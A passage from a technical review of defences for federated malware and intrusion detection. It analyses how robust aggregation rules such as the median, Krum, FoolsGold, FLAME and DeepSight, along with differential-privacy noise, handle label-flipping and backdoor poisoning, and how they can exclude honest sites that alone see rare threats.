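With no attackers, averaging was the best rule, and the trimmed means did slightly better than the median. Rey and colleagues plotted these scores without giving the numbers, and did not break the scores down by malware family. They had merged all ten attack types into one class, so their results cannot show whether the median lowered detection of a particular family. The data would have allowed a breakdown. The dataset's official entry, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *detection_of_IoT_botnet_attacks_N_BaIoT* (2018), suggests using the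 ten attacks and normal traffic as eleven separate classes.

Even a breakdown would not have settled the matter, because most sites knew both families. Suppose, as in the worm example, that a site with a family sends +1 for some parameter and a site without it sends 0. With eight sites, the rules return these values:

| Sites with the family | Average | Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | Median |
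|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this experiment, six or seven of the eight sites had Mirai traffic, depending on which device was left out, so the robust rules would have strengthened the Mirai signal. The top three rows show the damage to a rarely encountered family, but the study did not cover those cases.

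To measure it, a researcher could leave one family's traffic at a single site, remove it from the other seven, and train under each rule with no attackers. The number to report is the other sites' recall on that family, at a fixed rate of false alarms. Let $r_{\text{avg}}$ be this recall under averaging, $r_{\text{rule}}$ the recall under a robust rule, and $r_0$ the recall when no site has the family. The share of the benefit that survives the robust rule is

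$$\frac{r_{\text{rule}} - r_0}{r_{\text{avg}} - r_0}.$$

The run without the family is essential, because the detector may recognise many of the family's samples from their similarity to related malware. For Mirai in this dataset, $r_0$ is probably so high that losing the family's data would make little difference. A better candidate would be a family that the other sites' data do not help to detect. Moving the family from one device to another would separate its effect from that of the device, and adding a second, third and fourth holder would show how many devices must hold the family before its signal reaches the shared model.

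### Families are rarer than differences in normal traffic

Every site has plenty of normal traffic, so if the shared model fits that traffic badly, the site soon notices the false alarms and can adjust its own threshold. But if the shared model loses the ability to detect a malware family, a site that has never encountered that family gets no such warning, and no local adjustment can replace the missing samples.

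The number of samples varies widely between malware families. The benchmark dataset *EMBER2024* (2025) has 1.36 million malicious files with a family label, from 6,787 families. Twelve families have more than 10,000 files each, while 3,124 have five or fewer. Those 3,124 are 46 per cent of all families but account for at most 1.2 per cent of the labelled files. A defence could therefore exclude every sample of nearly half the families from a federation's training, and overall recall would fall by little more than a percentage point even if the detector then missed all of those files.

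The most common malware families also change over time, as *MADAR* (2025) found for the top ten in an older EMBER dataset. In the newer EMBER dataset, 75 families appear at least ten times in the test files but never in the training files. The first site to encounter such a family has only a handful of files from which to update the shared model, whereas a site with unusual normal traffic can send much the same update round after round.

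*MADAR* also found that malware families overlap in their measured features. How this affects an honest site depends on what the shared model predicts. If the model only separates malware from harmless files, overlap helps, because the other sites already train it to label similar files as malicious. The update from the site with the new family then looks more ordinary, and excluding it does less harm. If the model names the family, that site has to train it not to give similar files the name that the other sites use, so the site's correct labels contradict theirs, much as an attacker's would.

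### Honest mistakes that look like label flipping

Many organisations take family names from antivirus products, which often disagree. One family, for example, is called Andromeda, Gamarue or Wauchos. Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025) built *ClarAVy*, a tool that combines the verdicts of many products into one name. It beat every earlier tool they tested but was right for only 64.2 per cent of files in one reference collection and 56.9 per cent in another. No product gave the true name for 18.6 per cent of the files in the first collection, so no method of combining verdicts could have found it.

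A training step depends only on the record and its label, so an analyst who mislabels a file accidentally produces the same update as an attacker who does it deliberately. The pattern over many files may differ, because honest mistakes tend to confuse related families. Joyce and colleagues found that their tool had wrongly labelled 168 files as Zeus, a well-known family, and that 133 of these belonged to variants built on Zeus's code. An attacker who knew this could copy the pattern by swapping labels only between related families.

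Honest errors can look coordinated. Some antivirus companies license their scanning engine to others, and some products copy other products' results, so two organisations with different products may make the same mistake on the same files. A defence that treats similar deviations as a sign of collusion could flag both organisations.

Keeping only the labels that the tool is confident about raises accuracy to about 90 per cent on the first collection. But Joyce and colleagues warn that the remaining files are probably less evasive or better covered by antivirus products. A site that cleaned its data this way might throw out the samples that no other site has. Confusing one family with another does no harm to a detector that only separates malware from harmless files, and antivirus companies put more effort into that distinction than into naming families. The labels in N-BaIoT have neither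 problem, because the researchers infected the devices themselves.

### Family skew and poisoning in recent studies

Recent research on federated malware detection has mostly studied family skew and poisoning separately. Taiwo, Nişan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of skew in *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity*. They turned program files into images and divided three collections, with 10 to 25 classes each, among 50 sites. Five sites took part in each of 100 rounds. At the most uneven split they illustrate ($\alpha = 0.01$), a site held mostly one or two classes. Accuracy and stability fell as the split became more uneven. The server used plain averaging, and there were no attackers.

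Taiwo and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when a round's data covered the classes more evenly. They measured this by class entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c ,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of class $c$ among the round's records. Choosing sites so as to raise $H$ gave better accuracy than choosing them at random. This treats a site with unusual classes as an asset, the reverse of what Krum does, but the benefit depends on the number of records. If a round has two equally common classes, $H$ is 1. A third class with a tenth of the records raises it to 1.37, and one with a thousandth raises it only to 1.01. The method also relies on class counts, which a malicious site could falsify to get itself chosen, and it offers nothing to a federation in which every site takes part in every round.

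*FedP3E*, a method for detecting malware on connected devices, goes further and gives sites entirely different classes of N-BaIoT traffic. *FedP3E* (2025) reports that the method consistently outperformed plain averaging and FedProx, a variant that keeps each site's model close to the shared one, but neither of these is a defence against poisoning. Sites exchange prototypes, which are compact summaries of their data, only when the shared model's overall accuracy falls below a set level, so losing the ability to detect a rare family might never trigger the exchange.

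Malware can be missed even when the data is not skewed across sites. Mashreghi, Badiei and Piran (2026), in *Consensus-Constrained Dual-Federated Optimization with Client-Side Dynamic Weighting*, divided three Android malware datasets among 5, 10 or 15 sites, with the same mix of data at each site and no attackers. On two of the datasets, methods based on averaging still often assigned everything to the larger class after 5 or 10 rounds. Their method reached 95.4 per cent accuracy over all the settings. A test of a robust rule over so few rounds would need plain averaging as a baseline.

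Taiwo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Eslamnejad and colleagues, which found federated malware detectors vulnerable to label flipping and proposed two defences based on density. Such defences look for updates that have few others near them, and an update from the only site with a new family is likely to fit that description. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which tests a defence on images, notes that flipped labels can produce updates of ordinary size, so limiting update size does not help. The defence matched the best accuracy on handwritten digits, 98.7 per cent, but its detection remained limited when sites held very different classes and attackers falsified their reports to the server.

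## Rare attacks under median aggregation and privacy noise

Rey and colleagues had a single attack class, but Tory, Ali and colleagues reported detection separately for nine types of attack in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026). They also had each site add random noise during training to protect its records, and asked whether the noise and the median together weaken detection of rare attacks.

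Tory and colleagues took their traffic from UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of 175,341 records. They divided the records at random among ten sites, so all the sites had the same mix of attacks. The server combined the sites' updates with the coordinate-wise median. In some runs, two or four sites were malicious and either flipped their labels or corrupted their updates with large random numbers. Tory and colleagues chose the median after a trial in which four malicious sites lowered its F1 score by only 0.3 per cent, less than they lowered the scores of Krum or the trimmed mean.

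### Clipping and noise

An observer can sometimes reconstruct training records from a site's update. The oilfield scheme hid the updates from the servers. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can affect what comes out of training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $y$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of outcomes,

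$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(y)\in S] + \delta .$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Apart from the small allowance $\delta$, adding a record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely at $\varepsilon=1$ and 20 times as likely at $\varepsilon=3$.

The usual way to train a network under this limit changes each training step as follows.

1. The site computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every record in the batch.
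2. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to that length: $g_i \leftarrow g_i \min(1, C/\lVert g_i\rVert)$.
3. It adds up the shortened gradients and adds random noise to every parameter, with standard deviation $\sigma C$. The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and takes a step with it.

Clipping and noise reduce accuracy most on rare classes, even when one organisation trains alone. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model on handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500. Accuracy on the eights was 97 per cent with ordinary training, 93 per cent with clipping alone, 93 per cent with noise alone and 77 per cent with both. Accuracy on the twos, which were still common, fell only from 99 to 98 per cent.

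This is partly because a batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, compared with about 28 of each other digit. With $C=1$, the eights together could push the model by at most 2 or 3 in any direction, while the noise in that direction was typically 0.8. The eights' gradients were long enough to outweigh the noise when they weren't clipped. Even clipped gradients could slowly adjust the parameters that only the eights needed if no noise was added.

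Tory and colleagues suggest that a robust rule makes the problem worse. They hypothesize that noise scatters honest updates about rare attacks until they overlap with malicious ones, so the rule can no longer preserve the honest ones. They call this geometric indistinguishability and offer it as an interpretation, but did not measure the overlap.

### Detection as privacy tightens

Without noise, the detector's F1 score was 0.954. It fell to about 0.85 at $\varepsilon=3$ and 0.738 at $\varepsilon=1$. To see whether detection was less reliable for some attacks than others, Tory and colleagues divided the detection rate of the worst-detected class by that of the best-detected class, much as the AP ratio in the 2020 image experiment compared sites. They considered a ratio of 0.8 or more fair. With no attackers, the ratio fell from 0.750 without noise to 0.205 at $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=1$,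 the model detected 20 per cent of Worms and 52.5 per cent of Shellcode, the two rarest classes. At $\varepsilon=3$, it detected 80 to 100 per cent of Worms.

Tory and colleagues first used a learning rate of 0.05 at every privacy level, and the F1 score at $\varepsilon=1$ was 0.007. They initially attributed this to a basic conflict between privacy and robustness, but adjusting the learning rate to the privacy level raised the score to 0.738. They explain that stronger noise requires smaller steps, although in the caption to one of their graphs the rate rises as $\varepsilon$ falls and the noise grows.

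Tuning tends to improve overall accuracy more reliably than accuracy on rare classes. Demelius and colleagues tuned private models on six datasets at $\varepsilon=5$. Accuracy improved on all six, but the accuracy gap between groups narrowed on only three. It did not narrow on the handwritten digits dataset, from which they had removed about 90 per cent of the eights.

The privacy level is also in doubt. Tory and colleagues give a $\sigma$ of 0.189 at $\varepsilon=1$. A lower $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, yet Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a $\sigma$ of 0.8 and reached only $\varepsilon=6.23$. Although the two studies trained on different data, the true $\varepsilon$ in the first was probably well above 1, unless 0.189 is something other than the noise multiplier.

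### Five Worms samples

The 20 per cent for Worms is one detection in five samples, which gives an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 72 per cent. The model detected 42 of 80 Shellcode samples, for an interval of roughly 41 to 64 per cent. The evidence that strong privacy weakens the detection of rare attacks therefore comes mostly from Shellcode.

Tory and colleagues describe the five as all the Worms samples, spread over ten sites. But the detection rates of 20, 80 and 100 per cent imply a test on five samples. If those were all the samples, none would be left for training. The percentages given beside the class counts also imply a total of about 17,500 records, a tenth of the dataset, so five is more likely the number in the test set. The number each site trained on is unclear because the paper gives the share of Worms as 0.03 per cent in one place and 0.2 per cent in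 another, which would mean about five or about 35 samples per site.

The worst-to-best ratio depends on the same five Worms samples. The ratio is 0.205 and Worms is at 20 per cent, so the best class is at about 98 per cent. Detecting one more Worms sample would have doubled the ratio to 0.41. If Shellcode was the next worst class, leaving Worms out would have raised the ratio to 0.54.

### Why the ratio rises under attack

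These are the ratios for the standard network under each kind of attack:

| Privacy | No attackers | Labels flipped, 2 of 10 sites | Labels flipped, 4 of 10 | Random updates, 2 of 10 | Random updates, 4 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.750 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.763 | 0.774 |
| $\varepsilon=3$ | 0.473 | 0.498 | 0.581 | 0.484 | 0.509 |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 0.205 | 0.393 | 0.408 | 0.205 | 0.205 |

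In every row, the ratio is at least as high under attack as without attackers. The detector meets the 0.8 standard only when malicious sites are flipping labels. Tory and colleagues write that attacks lower the ratio further at $\varepsilon=3$, but their starting figure of 0.516 comes from a second network, which they designed to protect rare-attack signals. That network did no better at $\varepsilon=1$ without attackers, with a ratio of 0.204, but its ratio rose to 0.669 when four sites flipped labels.

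The ratio can rise because the worst class improves or because the best class gets worse. For the standard network at $\varepsilon=1$ with four sites flipping labels, the ratio was 0.408. If the network still detected one Worms sample in five, detection of the best class had halved, from 98 to 49 per cent. If it detected two in five, the best class could have stayed at 98 per cent. Tory and colleagues report that Worms detection remained at 20 per cent across the scenarios, which favours a decline in the best class. Shellcode detection must then have dropped a few points as well, since its usual 52.5 per cent is above 49.

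False alarms could also bring the ratio close to 1. The study's loss function suits a detector that only separates attacks from normal traffic. Such a detector would score a perfect 1 if it flagged every record, and close to 1 if it flagged a random tenth of them. Demelius and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding that tighter privacy made models look fairer as their predictions became more random. The ratio is hard to interpret without the individual detection rates and the false alarm rate.

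Tory and colleagues also describe a sharp loss of rare-attack detection as the malicious share rises from 20 to 40 per cent, but none of the ratios decreases over that range.

### Separating the median from the noise

All the per-class results come from runs with the median, so they cannot show how much of the loss it caused. There is good reason, though, to think that the noise did most of the damage. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's model lost 20 percentage points on its rare digit without any median. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, studied a small network mathematically and found that the upper limit on the error from noise is proportional to

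$$\frac{1}{\gamma F},$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of the training data that belongs to a class and $F$ is the strength of the class's features relative to the noise. Tory and colleagues counted 745 records of the commonest attack class for every Worms record. If the features of both were equally strong, the limit would be 745 times higher for Worms. Xu and Chen also found that accuracy can drop suddenly while the underlying error grows gradually, so a sharp decline as privacy tightens does not require a median either.

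A simple calculation suggests that the median added little. Suppose all ten sites send the same value $s$ for a parameter that helps to detect Worms, plus noise with standard deviation $\tau$. The average and the median are both centred on $s$, with standard deviations of $0.32\tau$ and $0.37\tau$. The median is about 18 per cent noisier than the average, but it does not filter out the signal.

Every site in this experiment had the same mix, so none was a rare-threat site. Tory and colleagues expect an uneven split to make matters worse. But when only one site has seen a threat, noise can weaken the median's filtering. In the ten-site worm example, the median of one +1 and nine zeros is 0. If every site adds noise much larger than 1, the infected site no longer stands out, and its +1 moves the median by about 0.1 on average, as much as it would move the mean. (Adding 1 to all ten values would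 move the median by exactly 1, and each site accounts for a tenth of that.) The model would still learn little about the worm in any one round, because the remaining noise is larger than this shift and not because the median filtered out the infected site as if it were an attacker.

The clearer conflict between noise and robust rules concerns protection from real attackers. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, start from a condition that is enough to make rules such as Krum and the median safe. If $G$ is an honest site's gradient, the condition is

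$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert G-\mathbb{E}G\rVert^2}}{\lVert \mathbb{E}G\rVert} \le k ,$$

where $k$ depends on the rule, the number of sites and the number of attackers. Privacy noise affects every parameter, so its total length grows with the square root of their number. Take a network with 2,319 parameters, the size used in the oilfield study, batches of 100 records, $\varepsilon=0.5$ per step and $\delta=10^{-5}$. By their formula, the noise would typically be about nine times as long as the longest gradient a site could otherwise send. The condition then fails and the guarantee goes with it, although the rule may still work against a particular attack.

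Tory and colleagues tested only an easy case. Random updates from four sites barely changed the ratio at $\varepsilon=1$, but random numbers push the model in no particular direction. An attacker trying to hide one rare attack would better test whether malicious updates resemble honest ones.

Other aggregation rules may respond differently to the same noise. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (2023) derives an error in which a factor that depends on the rule multiplies the effect of the noise. A rule with a smaller factor can reduce the damage, but *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proves a lower limit on the error of any method that is both private and robust.

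*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) tests a robust rule and noise separately and together. The test used synthetic data and 20 sites, five of which attacked by reversing and doubling their updates. The F1 score for the smaller of two classes was 0.030 with averaging, 0.024 with averaging and noise, 0.393 with a trimmed mean, and 0.119 with a trimmed mean and noise. Noise lowered the score far more under the trimmed mean, but the score with averaging was already close to zero. With both protections the model was right 65.1 per cent of the time, less than the roughly 70 per cent it would have scored by always choosing the larger class. The smaller class made up 30 per cent of the records, so the test provides little evidence about rare attacks.

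A master's thesis at James Madison University by Reines (2026) is better designed to isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. It compares Krum, the median and Bulyan, which selects updates much as Krum does and then trims each parameter. It uses CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and Edge-IIoTset, with both even and uneven splits, and its measures under poisoning include macro-F1 and per-class scores. The abstract gives no results and does not mention privacy noise.

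## FoolsGold, FLAME and DeepSight: three readings of similarity between updates

Krum and the median limit the influence of updates that lie far from the others. An attacker who controls several sites can benefit from this, because the updates from those sites lie close together and make each other look less like outliers. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposes a defence, FoolsGold, that instead reduces the weight of sites whose updates are too similar, so being unusual does not count against a site.

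### FoolsGold and colluding sites

Sybils are extra identities that one attacker uses to join a federation. Fung and colleagues assume that sybils send similar updates because they share a goal, while honest sites send different updates because each has its own data.

1. It adds up all the updates that site $i$ has sent so far, $H_i = \sum_t u_i^t$, which evens out the randomness of single rounds.
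2. It computes the cosine $c_{ij}$ of the angle between $H_i$ and $H_j$ for every pair of sites, giving more weight to the parameters that most affect the model's output. Site $i$'s highest cosine with any other site is $v_i$.
3. It protects honest sites that happen to resemble a sybil. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$.
4. It computes $a_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and divides the results by the largest of them, so that the most distinctive site has $a_i = 1$.
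5. It gives each site the weight

$$\alpha_i = \kappa\left(\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5\right),$$

cut off at 0 and 1, and adds the weighted updates to the model.

Fung and colleagues used $\kappa = 1$, which gives a site full weight if its $a_i$ is above about 0.62 and no weight if it is below about 0.38. The server doesn't need to know the number of attackers. On handwritten digits, FoolsGold withstood 990 sybils against ten honest sites.

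For intrusion detection, the FoolsGold paper used KDD Cup 99, an old benchmark of network traffic with 23 classes. Each of 23 honest sites held all the training records of a different class. The classes ranged from five records to more than 280,000. FoolsGold stopped five attackers that each passed off a different type of attack as normal traffic. It did worse against a single attacker, because there was no accomplice with similar updates. In that test it also wrongly treated an honest site as the attacker's accomplice, and the shared model became worse at recognising that site's class.

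Fung and colleagues suggest adding multi-Krum to FoolsGold, set to expect one attacker, to handle an attacker acting alone. In tests on handwritten digits, the combination stopped both a lone attacker and a group of five. But multi-Krum could reject a site that sees rare threats, even if FoolsGold had accepted it.

The KDD Cup split suited FoolsGold because honest sites had nothing in common. Companies in the same industry may have very similar traffic, which could make their updates look like collusion.

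### FLAME and the majority cluster

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) relies on an honest majority instead. The server finds one dense group that contains more than half of the updates and discards the rest. It then limits the damage from any malicious updates inside the group.

1. The server computes the cosine distance, $1 - \cos(u_i, u_j)$, between every pair of updates.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, a density clustering algorithm, which looks for groups of points that lie closer to each other than to their surroundings. The smallest permitted cluster has $n/2+1$ members, so there can be only one. Every update outside it is an outlier, and the server rejects it.
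3. It takes the median length $S$ of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and shortens any accepted update that is longer than $S$.
4. It averages the accepted updates with equal weights and adds random noise with standard deviation $\lambda S$ to each parameter.

The noise is meant to erase what remains of a backdoor. In a test on traffic from internet-connected devices, with 40 of 100 sites malicious, noise used alone had to be so strong that accuracy fell to 54.2 per cent. After clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy was 100 per cent.

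FLAME's minimum cluster size implies that more than half of all sites must be honest and similar enough to form a single dense group. This is an assumption about how data are distributed among sites, although Nguyen and colleagues write that FLAME makes no specific one.

The traffic came from 78 devices of 24 types in homes and offices. Nguyen and colleagues divided each type's traffic among 20 to 200 sites, giving each site about three hours of it, or 2,000 to 3,000 packets. The attackers tried to make an anomaly detector accept traffic from 13 kinds of Mirai attack as normal, while keeping their models close to those of honest sites.

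The paper gives the filtering results only as percentages. Its "true positive rate" is the share of rejected models that were malicious, which is normally called precision. All the percentages for device traffic fit a test with 25 attackers among 100 sites, so it is possible to work out the counts:

| Defence | Honest sites rejected, of 75 | Attackers accepted, of 25 | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
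|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | 100% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 17 | 0 | 0% | 99.8% |
| FoolsGold | 37 | 7 | 100% | 99.2% |
| Krum | 75 | 1 | 100% | 84.0% |
| Median | – | – | 0% | 87.7% |

FLAME rejected 23 per cent of honest sites and FoolsGold 49 per cent. Honest sites with the same type of device have similar traffic, so FoolsGold can be expected to mistake them for colluders. The similarity also explains how FLAME could reject 17 honest sites with almost no loss of accuracy, since the other 58 had much the same data.

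FLAME can reject more honest sites when there are fewer attackers. With 100 sites, the cluster needs only 51 members, so up to 49 honest sites could fall outside it when nobody attacks. With 40 attackers, there are 60 honest sites and at most nine can be left out. In a test with 40 attackers, precision was 95.2 per cent, which corresponds to two rejected honest sites. In runs without attackers, FLAME needed 1.67 extra rounds on average to come within one per cent of the undefended model's accuracy. This small delay does not show which sites FLAME rejected.

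A dense majority can also contain most of the attackers. Nguyen and colleagues tested 200 sites, including 80 attackers that varied their poisoned data to make their updates more similar to the honest ones. By the reported percentages, the clustering filter accepted nearly all the attackers and rejected about two thirds of the honest sites. The backdoor succeeded every time with the filter alone, but clipping and noise reduced its success to zero.

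### DeepSight and the variety of a site's data

*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), by some of the same researchers, argues that defences which exclude deviating models also remove honest sites with unusual data. It therefore considers what kind of data produced an update, as well as how far the update lies from the others.

DeepSight assumes that a backdoored model comes from less varied data than an honest one, because the attacker concentrates on a single false association. The server estimates from each update how varied the training data were, and flags updates that seem to come from narrow data. It also clusters similar updates, then accepts or rejects each cluster as a whole according to how suspicious its members are. The server can therefore keep honest sites with unusual data even if they form a small cluster far from the majority.

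A standard result about neural classifiers shows why an update can reveal this. Each class has an offset in the output layer that raises or lowers its score. If the model turns its scores into probabilities in the usual way, one training step at site $i$ changes the offset of class $c$ by

$$\Delta b_c = \eta\,\bigl(p_i(c) - \bar q_i(c)\bigr),$$

where $p_i(c)$ is the share of the site's records labelled $c$, and $\bar q_i(c)$ is the average probability that the model gives to $c$ on the site's records. Suppose 60 per cent of a site's records have a label that the model has so far given almost no probability. That label's offset rises by $0.6\eta$, and the other offsets fall by the same amount in total. The server can see that one label dominates the data, but it can't see whether the label is correct. A site with a flood of genuine worm traffic can therefore look as narrow as an attacker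 that has mislabelled most of its records.

*DeepSight* clips updates to weaken any poisoned ones that escape its filter. Together, filtering and clipping mitigated the strongest backdoor attacks of the time and hardly affected performance on ordinary data. *FL-CLEANER* left DeepSight and FoolsGold out of its comparison because both sometimes let an attacker's update through, and some broad attacks can ruin a model with a single malicious update.

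### Six offices, three plants and one attacker

The three schemes give very different results in a small mixed federation. Suppose six office networks, three industrial plants and one attacker train a detector together. Updates from any two offices have a cosine of 0.8, as do updates from any two plants, while updates from an office and a plant have a cosine of 0.2. The attacker is a hijacked office that sends an ordinary office update plus a malicious part of equal length, orthogonal to all ordinary updates. The malicious part divides the attacker's cosines by $\sqrt 2$, giving about 0.57 with the offices and 0.14 with the plants.

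**FoolsGold.** The highest cosine $v_i$ is 0.8 for every honest site and 0.57 for the attacker. Step 3 lowers the attacker's similarity to the offices to $0.57 \times 0.57/0.8 \approx 0.4$. The attacker's $a_i$ is then 0.6 and each honest site's is 0.2, which rescale to 1 and 0.33. Since 0.33 is below the cutoff of 0.38, all nine honest sites get a weight of zero, and the shared model learns only from the attacker.

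This failure depends on having a single attacker and very similar honest sites. If a second attacker sends a near copy of the first one's update (cosine similarity 0.95), both attackers get zero weight and all the honest sites get full weight. If updates from sites of the same kind have a cosine similarity of only 0.4, all ten sites get full weight, including the lone attacker.

**FLAME** needs a cluster of at least six members. The six offices are 0.2 apart, the attacker is 0.43 from the nearest office, and the plants are 0.8 from the offices. HDBSCAN picks the six offices, so FLAME rejects the attacker and all three plants, which make up a third of the honest sites. Six offices are just enough to form the cluster. With five offices and four plants, any cluster of six or more would have to include the attacker, because it is closer to the offices than the plants are.

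**DeepSight.** Suppose the server rejects a cluster if at least half of its updates seem to come from narrow data. The offices and the plants form separate clusters, and the server keeps both because their traffic is varied. The attacker forms its own cluster, which the server rejects if mislabelled records dominate the attacker's data. If those records are only a small part of the data, the attacker looks as varied as an office, so the server keeps its update and has to limit the damage by clipping.

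Now suppose one plant is the only site to see a new intrusion. Learning from it adds a part of equal length to the plant's update, again in a direction of its own. The update's cosine similarity falls to 0.57 with the other plants' updates and 0.14 with the offices' updates.

FoolsGold now calculates the same $a_i$ for this plant as for the attacker. It gives both full weight and the other eight sites none. FLAME still keeps only the six offices, so the shared model learns nothing from the new intrusion. DeepSight keeps the plant's update if the intrusion is a modest part of the plant's data. If the intrusion dominates the plant's logs, the data look narrow, and the outcome depends on the clustering. DeepSight keeps the update if it is clustered with those of the other two plants, because only one of the three is suspicious, but removes it if it is in a cluster by itself.

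| Scheme | Sites kept at first | Sites kept when one plant alone sees a new intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | The attacker | The attacker and that plant |
| FLAME | Six offices | Six offices |
| DeepSight | Offices and plants | Offices and plants, though it may reject that plant if the intrusion dominates its data |

The results are this clear-cut because of the cosines chosen, and real updates would vary more. FoolsGold and FLAME make opposite errors here because FoolsGold treats the offices' agreement as evidence against them, while FLAME treats it as evidence in their favor. That difference does not depend on the exact numbers.

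### Clusters that follow the data

Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to such clusters when honest sites hold very different data. They divided photographs among sites, increasing the share of each site's images that came from one class. On the most uneven splits, FLAME's filter no longer detected the poisoned models. The noise still kept the backdoor out, and accuracy fell only from 91.9 to 91.0 per cent. But they measured this in a round when the shared model was almost fully trained, so excluding honest sites could do little harm.

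FLAME lowered accuracy much more in *FL-CLEANER*'s tests, which ran for 50 rounds with 30 per cent of sites malicious. On unevenly split handwritten digits, one backdoor attack succeeded on only 9.1 per cent of its targets without a defence. FLAME reduced that to zero, but accuracy fell from 92.8 to 16.8 per cent. On pictures of clothing, the same attack succeeded every time without a defence. FLAME cut its success rate to 23.4 per cent and lowered accuracy from 59.6 to 54.1 per cent. *FL-CLEANER* attributes the losses to the exclusion of too many honest sites.

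Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, tested whether attackers form a separate group. Their experiment used pictures of clothing and 20 sites, five of which flipped the labels of two classes. They reduced each update to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the updates vary most, and plotted the results. When all sites had the same mix of classes, the honest updates lay close together, clearly separated from the malicious ones. When 90 per cent of each site's data came from its own favoured classes, the honest updates lay far from each other and the attackers no longer stood out.

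This evidence is visual, as Li and colleagues gave no measure of how well the groups separated and did not run a clustering algorithm on the three numbers. The 20 sites were also divided into four groups of five, with the same data mix within each group, and the attackers made up one whole group. The attackers may well have formed their own cluster in the skewed test, but so would each honest group, and nothing in the updates would show which cluster was malicious. Li and colleagues conclude that the server needs additional information. One later design gets it by clustering the sites' evaluations of each other's models.

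Li and colleagues ran a test on handwritten digits with equally skewed data, in which the attackers relabelled fives as eights. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean had 0 per cent accuracy on nines, which the attack did not target. FLTrust reached 77 per cent on nines. Li and colleagues' own method, which scores each site's model class by class on clean data at the server, reached 88 per cent, so the skew alone did not make nines unlearnable. They did not run plain averaging on the skewed data, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the robust rules.

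### Clustering reconstruction errors

*FL-CLEANER*, also called FedCLEAN, compares how the sites' models process the same inputs. Before training, the server trains its own copy of the model on a small set of labelled examples, 250 in most tests. It records the activation maps, which are the outputs of the model's internal layers, and trains an autoencoder to reconstruct them. In each round, it runs the same examples through every site's model, subtracts the geometric median of the activation maps, and measures the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the remainder.

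The server sorts the sites by this error and accepts the one with the lowest. It keeps accepting the next site as long as the gap to the previous one is at most

$$\delta = 0.3\,(\max_i \epsilon_i - \min_i \epsilon_i),$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is site $i$'s error. At the first larger gap, it blocks all the remaining sites. The assumption is that honest errors form an unbroken sequence, with attackers well beyond its end.

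Because $\delta$ grows with the range of errors, an attacker's presence can stop the server from blocking an unusual honest site. Suppose nine honest sites have errors from 1.0 to 1.8, in steps of 0.1, and a tenth has 2.8. Then $\delta$ is 0.54, and the server blocks the tenth site because its error is 1.0 above the next highest. If an attacker joins with an error of 10, $\delta$ rises to 2.7, so the server accepts the unusual site and blocks only the attacker. This may be why *FL-CLEANER* blocked a few honest sites when there was no attacker but none during the broad attacks.

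Those rejection rates for honest sites, all under 1 per cent, are among the lowest reported for these defences. But they come from handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and *FL-CLEANER* includes no intrusion data and reports no recall for rare classes. The server's examples came from the test set, which covered every class. If the server's examples didn't include a new intrusion, a model trained on that intrusion might process them normally and pass the check, and so might a model trained to hide it.

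### Density clustering for device traffic

*FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026) applied density clustering to intrusion detection on connected devices. The server computes the geometric median of the updates and runs DBSCAN, a simpler relative of HDBSCAN that links points within a fixed radius of each other. It keeps the main cluster, discards the other updates, and weights each remaining update in proportion to $e^{2s_j}$, where $s_j$ is the update's cosine similarity to the geometric median of the accepted updates.

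Two updates are enough to form a cluster, but the server keeps only the largest cluster and discards the rest. If the radius of 0.5 refers to cosine distance, the server would discard the three plants in the example, which would form their own cluster, and keep the attacker, which is 0.43 from the offices. The outcome could differ in practice, since Alkazaz describes clustering both by similarity scores and on the update vectors themselves.

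The weights reduce the influence of unusual sites that pass the filter. An update at right angles to the geometric median gets less than a seventh of the weight of one that points in the same direction as the median. Alkazaz presents the weighting as a correction for differences between honest sites, and it raised the average score.

The tests used two public datasets, CIC-IoT2023, with 33 types of attack, and ToN-IoT, with nine. There were 100 simulated sites, ten of which took part in each round. These are F1 scores on very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$):

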